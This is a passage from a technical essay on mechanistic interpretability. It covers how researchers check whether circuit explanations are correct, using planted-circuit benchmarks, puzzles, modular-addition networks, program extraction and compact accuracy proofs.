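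Wilson Wu and colleagues checked their own account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for trained networks. This is a demanding test, because a description that gets important parts of the weights wrong is unlikely to support a strong guarantee. But it doesn't show that their description is the only one that fits, since another description of the same weights might support an equally good proof. The outcome also isn't entirely reassuring about larger models, because two teams reached conflicting conclusions even though the networks were small and simple and researchers had complete access to them.

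### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to state an explanation's assumptions. In their position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu ask authors to say whether they are making a causal claim, how they think the evidence singles out that claim, and what assumptions this requires. They also ask authors to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For a circuit found by patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a route that is normally idle.

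None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without saying what would justify that, and three more did this to some extent. A second audit of 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, which can't show whether a paper has such a section.

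The audit also measures the form of a disclosure more than its substance. It records no test of falsifiability for the GPT-2 name circuit, even though Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would show that their circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some. A list of assumptions is useful mainly because other researchers can use it to decide what to test, so it would be a poor substitute for the tests themselves.

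Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines and an online platform where people can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms of published work. Their draft guidelines include reporting negative cases, trying a method on random baselines, and testing explanations on new kinds of input. They warn against treating the guidelines as a definitive checklist, since a study can pass every item and still be wrong. The platform would need many people to do unglamorous checking. It might have revealed the group-multiplication dispute sooner, but someone would still have had to do the mathematics that resolved it.

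A more direct approach is to find an experiment for which two explanations predict different results. In the XOR circuit, for example, two explanations differ on whether changing P alone will change the output. But researchers have to think of the rival explanation before they can test it. They also can't test hundreds of thousands of explanations of a large model one at a time, so they have to concentrate on the differences that matter for their claim.

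Repeating the work with different random seeds is also useful. Researchers can rerun the analysis on the same network to see whether the method gives a stable result, or retrain the network to see whether the same mechanism reappears. A method might give the same wrong answer every time, and two networks might learn different mechanisms that are both real. Rerunning an analysis takes fairly little compute because researchers can reuse saved activations, but retraining a large language model is usually impractical. Changing the analysis settings can be just as informative. Lin and Liu cite work by Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

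Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid having to name the algorithm at all. They ask whether two networks share an interpretation, which they call interpretive equivalence. Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't seem to matter for the task. It then checks whether a variant's internal activations resemble those of its own parent more than those of the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, each should come out closer about half the time. Over n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

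1 − |s/n − 1|,

where s is the number of times the variant was at least as close to its parent. The score is 1 if the comparisons split evenly and 0 if the parent always wins.

They tested this on transformers built by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, with 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the measure also reflected how closely two algorithms were related. On the task with Mary and John, earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

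If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one that works in the same way. But the method doesn't identify the shared explanation, so two teams could agree that two networks are equivalent and still disagree about how both work. Sun and Toneva also relied on known circuits to decide which parts of the language models they could safely alter. If several circuits fit equally well, researchers who rely on one of them are already assuming part of the answer. To apply the method to a dispute, researchers could build a set of networks by hand for each rival algorithm and see which set the trained network resembles.

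### When several explanations can all be right

Some explanations that seem to compete are compatible. A program can be accurately described as following a general method for reducing errors, a particular version of that method, or that version with particular settings. Similarly, one team may say that GPT-2 discards the repeated name while another lists the heads that pass on its position. The second account adds detail to the first. Williams and colleagues' comparison with organs, cells and molecules applies well to such cases, where it would be misguided to demand one correct explanation.

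Méloux and colleagues designed their study so that the competing explanations couldn't each be right at a different level of detail. They fixed both the behaviour to explain and the level, and counted explanations that made different claims about the same neurons. The output of the XOR circuit can't depend only on P and also only on Q.

Two explanations of a network compete only if they predict different results for some experiment. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions, so no experiment could favour either. If two explanations of a network were like that, researchers could choose the more convenient one. If their predictions differ, there is a fact to discover, even if nobody has done the experiment yet. Both explanations may also be incomplete, as when a circuit's output depends on two neurons and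 each explanation mentions only one.

Some researchers take the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. Under this view, researchers also need to state what the explanation is for. Someone can use the carry direction to change Llama's answers by ten whether or not the model uses it for addition, but the same direction could badly mislead someone who wants to know why Llama got a particular sum wrong.

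## Do the methods find the right mechanism when it is known in advance?

Researchers can count a method's mistakes by testing it on a system whose mechanism they already know. If they don't know the mechanism, they can still test the method's explanation, but a rival explanation might pass the same tests, and they can't tell how often the method is right. Suppose a known circuit has 10 connections and a method proposes 12, of which 9 are correct. The method's precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%.

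### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists have the same problem with the brain. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and read or change any transistor. The three "behaviours" they studied were the start-ups of the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

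Engineers know what a good explanation of this chip looks like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. For instance, it might add the numbers in two registers (small data stores). The circuit that does the adding consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while 1,560 others each stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 belong to simple components such as adders, which one game happened to need during start-up and a fourth game might need too, but by the usual logic of such experiments some of them would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

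Recordings were also misleading. A few transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, although they had no direct part in setting it. Assuming that transistors act independently gave badly wrong predictions of how many would switch together, even though most pairs were barely correlated. Granger causality, a method that infers influence from timing, correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. For Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

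None of this revealed the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions. Part of the trouble was the choice of behaviour, because starting a game involves many different operations. Jonas and Kording think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. They also say they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

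A chip is very different from a brain or a trained network. A small team designed it, its transistors have far fewer inputs than neurons do, and it does much less in parallel. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but point out that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor, it behaves the same way every time, and experimenters have complete access to it.

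That is a good reply, but it overlooks a difference between the processor and a trained network. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their code, which the processor reads from memory, so experiments on the transistors alone could not have found what distinguishes the games. A trained network stores its behaviour in its weights, so ablating a neuron might reveal more than disabling a transistor. Jonas and Kording also didn't try anything like an interchange intervention. Their results are a strong warning about ablations and recordings, but a fair test of circuit-finding methods needs a neural network with a known mechanism.

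### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to get a network with a known mechanism is to write its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Tracr turns operations that treat each position separately into MLP layers, and operations that select positions and average a value over them into attention heads.

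One program calculates what fraction of the characters so far are x, the same task Miller and colleagues used in their work on ablation. Given the text "xacx", it marks each x with 1 and every other character with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP layer does the marking and a later attention head does the averaging. The compiler reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable, so anyone can look up where the network stores each one.

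Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and none of their features overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The x-counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14.

A compressed network for sorting numbers was also almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's. The original had a separate slot for each position that a number could move to, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Training had changed part of the mechanism with almost no effect on the answers, so the program was no longer an exact standard for checking explanations of the network. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar", even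 for methods that pass all of them.

### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains networks to use a mechanism chosen in advance. It first assigns the steps of an algorithm to particular attention heads and MLP layers. During training, it performs the same interchange interventions on the algorithm and the network, and penalises the network when their outputs differ.

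A network can pass this swapping test even if parts outside the algorithm can affect its output. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2 and part P should compute 3x. Two spare parts, Q and R, each hold a copy of x, and the network outputs P + 2 + Q − R. Because Q and R cancel, the output is always right, even when P's value is swapped between inputs. But changing Q alone changes the output, although Q has no place in the algorithm. Gupta and colleagues therefore intervened on the spare parts too, and penalised any change in the output. They continued training until the networks passed both kinds of test on all the validation data.

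InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. Gupta and colleagues based 85 on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of GPT-2's circuit for choosing between two names. In the example they plot, the weights are distributed much as they are in an ordinarily trained network.

Even when the circuit is known in advance, which parts of the model matter depends somewhat on the test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only parts inside the circuit mattered, but when they set activations to zero, parts outside it mattered too. This may mean that the planted circuits are not completely accurate, or it may be another sign that setting activations to zero is unreliable.

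### How the circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tried five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which patches connections and discards those that make little difference, did clearly better than a version of subnetwork probing that learns which components it can remove. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, showed no clear difference between the two.

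Edge attribution patching, a faster method, did poorly. It uses the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes, to estimate the effect of patching each connection. A refinement called integrated gradients, which combines estimates from several points between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC.

The way Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits may have affected this ranking. They found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the intervention tests were perfect. Small gradients would weaken methods that depend on them, so such a method could fail on InterpBench and still work on an ordinary network.

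Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared a wider range of methods on four ordinary language models and one network with a planted circuit for the name task. On the planted circuit, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it. Guessing should score about 0.5 and a perfect method 1. There is no answer key for the ordinary models, so Mueller and colleagues measure how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, over circuits of many sizes:

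CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk.

Here Cₖ is a circuit containing a fraction k of the model's connections, chosen by the method. Its faithfulness f is 1 if it performs like the intact model and 0 if it performs like a model with everything ablated. The best possible CMD is therefore 0. Some results for the name task follow.

| Method | Planted circuit (1 is best) | GPT-2 small (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
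| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Edge attribution patching, values from an altered sentence | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Patching each connection separately gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small, but did worse than random on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. Too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5, not far below it, so I don't expect the number of examples to be the whole explanation.

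The table shows that a method's faithfulness score poorly predicts whether it will find a known circuit. It doesn't show that the circuits found in GPT-2 are wrong, because the two columns come from different networks. Attribution patching with average values came second on the planted circuit but was mediocre on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues expected methods that take values from altered sentences to do better on GPT-2, since the faithfulness test uses the same kind of ablation. Even the best score on the planted circuit, 0.81, means the method ranks the wrong connection higher in about one comparison in five.

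A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the carry in addition. In Llama 3.1 8B's best layer, swapping the carry at the location found by distributed alignment search gave the predicted result 65% of the time. The failures could mean that the method didn't find the variable or that Llama doesn't use it. If the variable had been planted in the model, only the first explanation would be possible.

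Later entries have improved the faithfulness results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. One team combined the rankings of several existing methods, and another discarded connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Both matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on many of the ordinary models, but none of the new entries has a score on the planted circuit.

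### Recovering a hidden rule

A puzzle can test everything a human investigator does, whereas benchmarks test automatic methods. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two puzzles that Casper set in 2023. He invented rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each set of labels, and asked people to recover the rules and explain the networks. He wanted to prevent solvers from choosing problems that were easy to interpret.

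The first network sorted handwritten digits into two classes. Casper said that the rule was simple and gave one clue, an image of a handwritten 1. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) plotted the activations of a 200-neuron layer in two dimensions and found that they formed a V, with one class at the corner and the other along the arms. Feature visualisation suggested that some neurons detected a 1 and others its negative. The clue image lay at the end of one arm, and its negative lined up with the other arm.

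After some trial and error, they proposed that the network computes a similarity score and puts images with middling scores in class 0 and the rest in class 1. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images. Casper's actual rule used the total difference in pixel values between an image and the clue. If every pixel cᵢ of the clue is either 0 or 1, and the pixels xᵢ of the other image lie between 0 and 1, then

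Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ| = Σcᵢ − 2Σxᵢ(cᵢ − ½).

The left side is Casper's distance, and the last sum is the solvers' score. The two rules are therefore equivalent except where the clue has grey pixels.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the mechanism, in which 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative and 121 do nothing. Disabling the 31 neurons reduced the network's performance to chance on images that resembled the negative and barely affected its performance on other images. They then used causal scrubbing, which replaces each neuron's activation with its activation on another image that should be equivalent under their account. Between 93% and 94% of the network's labels stayed the same when the replacement images had similar enough scores.

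This was a good explanation, but the clue makes it weaker evidence that people can discover a mechanism from the weights. Casper regretted giving the clue, because it let someone else find the rule just by experimenting with inputs. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the clue.

In the second puzzle, a one-layer transformer sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. Casper's rule combined several inequalities with a term that depended on the remainder after dividing by 8. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't recover the rule. They found that the network did almost all its computation in its embeddings, the stored activations that represent each input number, and argued that nobody could feasibly work out the rule from the network. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk".

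Casper thinks the second network labelled points by interpolating from nearby examples instead of learning a program, and that researchers who choose convenient cases may wrongly expect to find programs everywhere. One network is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, particularly since the first network did learn something close to its rule. But the result shows that knowing the rule behind the labels is different from knowing the mechanism, since a solver who reported Casper's rule as the second network's algorithm would probably have been wrong. Casper also criticised both puzzles as toys and wanted later ones to use more realistic networks.

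### Weights and guesses in the Jane Street puzzle

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a much larger network with all its weights and asked people to work out what it did. The network took text and returned 0 for almost every input. A university student called Alex was one of the people who solved it.

Alex saw at once that the weights were whole numbers, so somebody had designed the network by hand. The last two layers compared 16 computed numbers with 16 stored ones. If d is the difference between a computed number and its stored counterpart, the network calculates

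ReLU(d − 1) − 2 ReLU(d) + ReLU(d + 1),

which is 1 when d = 0 and 0 for every other whole number. The network's output was positive only if all 16 matched.

Working out the rest from the weights was much harder. Alex spent hours tracing connections, then turned the network into a set of equations for a computer to solve. He merged neurons that only passed values along, which cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Further work reduced it to 20,000 variables, but the solver still couldn't finish.

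He made progress by asking what a puzzle designer would have built. The function had to be easy to compute and hard to reverse, which suggested a hash function, a standard way of turning text into a fixed-length code. The layer widths repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions use a similar number of blocks. He ran several hash functions on the same inputs and found that the output of MD5 matched the network's second-to-last layer. He eventually found the required input by trying pairs of English words, a form the puzzle had hinted at, until one produced the stored code.

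He therefore learned the final comparison, the stored code and the repeated structure from the weights, but he guessed the algorithm and confirmed the guess by running the network. He then did some impressive mechanistic work, matching the network's neurons to the variables in MD5 and tracing an error that appeared when the input was longer than 32 characters. Jane Street had not known about this bug, so he could not have inferred it from the designers' intentions.

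Success depended on knowing a list of likely algorithms, much as knowing about adders would have helped Jonas and Kording. Such a list would help less with a trained network, which may use an algorithm that nobody has written down.

### A simulated fish with the wrong wiring

When the mechanism is unknown, researchers often judge a model by how well it predicts. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this criterion on a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns in response to moving stripes. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the activity of 36 units in the fish's known neural circuit, and the search favoured programs with small prediction errors.

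In one search, the language model received no information about the circuit. In the other, its instructions described which groups of units feed into which others and listed the individual connections between the first two groups. They didn't include the connections' strengths, or which ones excite and which inhibit.

| Error of the best program | Unconstrained search | With structural information |
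|---|---|---|
| Predictions for familiar stimuli | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predictions for a new stimulus | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Wiring | 8.33 | 0.26 |

The unconstrained program predicted activity, which ranged from 0 to 1, almost perfectly on familiar stimuli. To check its wiring, Lueckmann and colleagues calculated how a small change in each unit would affect every unit at the next step. The program largely missed the connections from the first group to the second, and it included connections within the second group, which has none. The other program avoided these false connections partly because its instructions ruled them out, but it did find a pattern of excitation and inhibition that closely matched the true circuit, including the relative strengths.

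Testing on a new stimulus showed that the best unconstrained program had the wrong mechanism, but the same test might miss other wrong programs. Among the top 50 programs from that search, the median error on the new stimulus was only about 0.008, yet the median wiring error was still 7.58. Predictive accuracy can even count against the right mechanism. When Lueckmann and colleagues withheld the visual input from the true circuit, it predicted worse than a rule that repeats the last observed activity.

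Researchers who study a trained network already know its wiring, but wiring helps them less than it did in the zebrafish search. In many layers, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next, so a list of connections rules out very few possible mechanisms. They would need to know which connections the network doesn't use for the behaviour, which is much of what circuit-finding methods are supposed to discover.

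### Are planted mechanisms too tidy?

All these planted mechanisms are probably tidier than those in a large language model. Each InterpBench network is small and does one task, and its training penalises any component outside the planted circuit that affects the output. This would discourage backup heads like those in GPT-2 small unless the designers had included them in the circuit. A method could therefore recover every InterpBench circuit and still go wrong when a network compensates for damage.

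A failure on a planted circuit is therefore usually more informative than a success. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that can't find the right circuits in their small networks won't give faithful results in the largest models. That seems right unless the planting itself caused the failure, as the small gradients may have done. Researchers could check for this by planting the same circuit in two ways and testing whether the method fails on both.

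A more convincing test would use a language model trained on ordinary text, with several mechanisms planted during training. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits in one network and planting them in directions instead of whole attention heads. Some circuits should share components with each other and with what the model learns on its own, and some should have backups. The builders would then have to confirm that the finished model still used the planted mechanisms, since the compressed sorting network changed its encoding while still giving the right answers.

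The analysts should not know what the builders planted, as in some audits of models trained to have a hidden goal. They would receive a list of behaviours, including some that the model had memorised. The memorised ones would serve a similar purpose to random-network controls. For each behaviour, the analysts would either name the parts and their roles or report that they had found no compact mechanism. In both cases, they would predict the results of interventions that the builders would carry out afterwards. At least some of the planted algorithms should be new, so that nobody could pick them from a list of familiar ones, the way Alex identified MD5. The builders should also check that planted parts don't stand out for irrelevant reasons, such as unusually small gradients, because analysts could then find them without understanding what they do.

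## What does a complete explanation of a small network look like?

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks avoid one weakness of planted mechanisms, because their mechanisms come from training. Their size also lets researchers try to explain everything a network does instead of one behaviour. The best-known attempt concerns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a limit p, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

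### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It had four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when it started getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

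According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network works like this:

1. It turns each input into waves. For a few frequencies w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number, it represents a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. This amounts to placing each number at an angle on a circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the waves, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). In effect, they add the two angles.
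3. For each possible answer c, the network computes cos(w(a+b−c)) and adds up the results over its frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c equals a+b modulo p. If p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, the sum is 9, so the correct c is 2.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
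| Score for k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One wave gives the right answer, but adding a second increases that answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113, the lead from a single wave would be less than 0.002. The trained network used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The network's weights and activations support this account. The matrix that turns the MLP neurons' activations into output scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of its size. The functions cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explain 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations along those directions. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of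 the variation.

Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the output scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) significantly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP layer's activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

The account also helped to explain grokking. The researchers measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and found that the mechanism formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as training removed what the network had memorised. This is better evidence for the account than another observation of the finished network, because nobody had designed the account to fit the training history.

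Modular addition is probably the clearest evidence that at least one trained network has an organisation people can state. It also partly supports the discovery claim. The researchers knew the task, but they found that the network uses waves by noticing unexpected periodic patterns inside it.

### The same task, a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this algorithm the Clock and found that similar networks can learn another, which they named the Pizza. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59. The standard one learned the Clock, while one with constant attention, which always drew equally from both inputs, learned the Pizza.

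The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. These are easy to build from ReLUs because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

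The two algorithms give different scores:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (5, 4), (2, 0) and (6, 3) all sum to 2 modulo 7. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for all three pairs, while the Pizza gives it 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. The Pizza's score is lowest for (6, 3) because 6 and 3 are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the lines are hard to tell apart.

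The rival accounts therefore make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested. In the network with constant attention, the score of the right answer depended strongly on a − b. When they kept only one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, so the circles partly compensate for inputs the others handle poorly. The standard network reached 100% with three.

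Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention ranging from constant to normal, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms, whose position depended on the network's width. But only about 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later work. A complete explanation of one network can therefore be of little use in explaining another that performs the same task perfectly.

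Some of this variety may disappear in a more abstract description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single algorithm at a higher level of abstraction. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the paper by Chughtai and colleagues that began the group-multiplication dispute, extends the Clock to other groups.

Researchers can also miss a simple mechanism by describing the network in the wrong terms. Networks that learn modular multiplication had seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to describing the networks with waves suited to addition. With waves suited to multiplication, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to convert multiplication into addition using logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 5 = 3⁵ and 4 = 3⁴, so 5 × 4 = 3⁵⁺⁴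 = 3⁹. Since 3⁶ = 1 modulo 7, this equals 3³, which is 6.

### Turning networks into programs

Nanda and colleagues' analysis took a lot of manual work. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated a similar process in *Opening the AI black box*. Their method, MIPS, turns a trained network into a Python program. They applied it to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in a set of numbers called the hidden state.

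MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights without changing its behaviour. Next, it looks for clusters in the hidden states and tries to match them to whole numbers or bits. It can then tabulate how each state follows from the last and search for a short formula that reproduces the table.

In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer's current digit and the carry bit. The resulting program adds from right to left and carries a one whenever at least two of the three bits at a position (the two input digits and the incoming carry) are 1. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to confirm that the program works for all binary numbers.

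MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples and not the networks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. This comparison therefore concerns writing programs, not explaining networks. The 62 tasks exclude any that the networks failed to learn perfectly. MIPS failed on some tasks because the hidden states were too noisy to match to exact values. On others, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network seemed to store a continuous quantity, which MIPS could not represent.

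A program can be precise enough to run without being an explanation people can follow. Without its simplifying step, MIPS produced such a program for a network that adds the last five numbers. Its variables started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and it used updates such as −b + c + 190. After simplification, the program stored five numbers and added them up.

### Checking every step

Getting the right output also doesn't show that a program's intermediate steps match the network's. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, proposed four conditions, or axioms, that compare an explanation with the network step by step. They require that, for all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

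- the explanation, run from the start, predicts the network's internal state at each step;
- each step of the explanation predicts the network's next state from its actual previous one;
- replacing the network's work up to any step with the explanation's leaves the final answer unchanged;
- replacing any single step does too.

Running the explanation from the start matters because small errors can build up. If each of 50 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of them.

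Palumbo and colleagues applied the test to a two-layer transformer that judges whether a logical formula, such as "(A or B) and (B or not C)", is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Their formulas had ten clauses of two terms each and up to five variables, which makes the task a version of 2-SAT, a problem with efficient algorithms. The network was right on 99.76% of test cases.

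The network apparently used brute force rather than the efficient textbook algorithm someone might have assumed it had learned. According to the analysis, the first layer reads the formula clause by clause. In the second, 34 neurons respond when particular assignments of true and false satisfy the formula, and if any of them is active, the network answers "satisfiable". With five variables there are only 32 possible assignments, so checking them all is feasible.

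The explanation has two versions of what the 34 neurons do. In the simple version, each neuron becomes active if at least one choice on a short list makes the formula true. In the detailed version, some choices can also make a neuron less active. The figures below are upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence.

| Test | First layer | 34 neurons, simple version | 34 neurons, detailed version |
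|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts the wrong internal state | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Substituting the explanation changes the final answer | 4.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple version was much worse at predicting the neurons but slightly better at preserving the network's answers. A test based only on answers would have favoured the less accurate description of the mechanism. The low error rates for answers also depended on setting active neurons to an artificially high value. Without that change, the substitution changed 13.5% of answers with the simple version and 24.9% with the detailed one.

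Palumbo and colleagues also tested the Clock account of Nanda's network. It matched the network perfectly when they ignored differences that had no effect on later steps. But when they compared the values in the middle step rounded to one decimal place, the account never matched, and they concluded that it did not fully capture the network's behaviour. The account seems to give the right algorithm but leave out some numerical detail.

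### Proving how accurate a network is

A person still has to decide which differences to ignore in a test like this. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested scoring an explanation by how well it helps prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every input proves the best possible bound, but that proof is very long. Someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of this work. Wherever the explanation has a gap, the proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained part could do, which weakens the bound.

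One study trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. They gave more attention to larger numbers and copied whatever they attended to. Increasing a number by one multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers were 60 and 59, the 60 would get roughly 77% of the attention.

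Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each network. One useful shortcut was a theorem that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones, which contain at most three different numbers. Other strategies used more of the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
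|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main paths separately and use simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining parts | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second strategy needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points looser. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 loosens the bound by a further 25 points. Gross and colleagues had hoped that better understanding would give shorter proofs and tighter bounds, but the shorter proofs, which used more understanding, gave looser bounds. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more faithful simplification tended to give tighter bounds.

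The last two rows show how much the combination of parts matters. Suppose one part of a network contributes 10 points when a certain number is even and 0 when it is odd, while a second part does the opposite. Together they always contribute 10. Working out the worst case for each part separately guarantees a total of only 0, because it treats the number as odd for the first part and even for the second.

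The main obstacle was the many small errors, with no apparent structure, that remained after Gross and colleagues removed the patterns they understood. A hundred unrelated errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10 in size, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that they all have the same sign. Checking that may require the very calculations the proof was supposed to avoid. In one case, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. A weak bound may therefore mean that the researchers misunderstood the mechanism, or only that they couldn't prove the errors were harmless.

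### Estimates that have to compete with sampling

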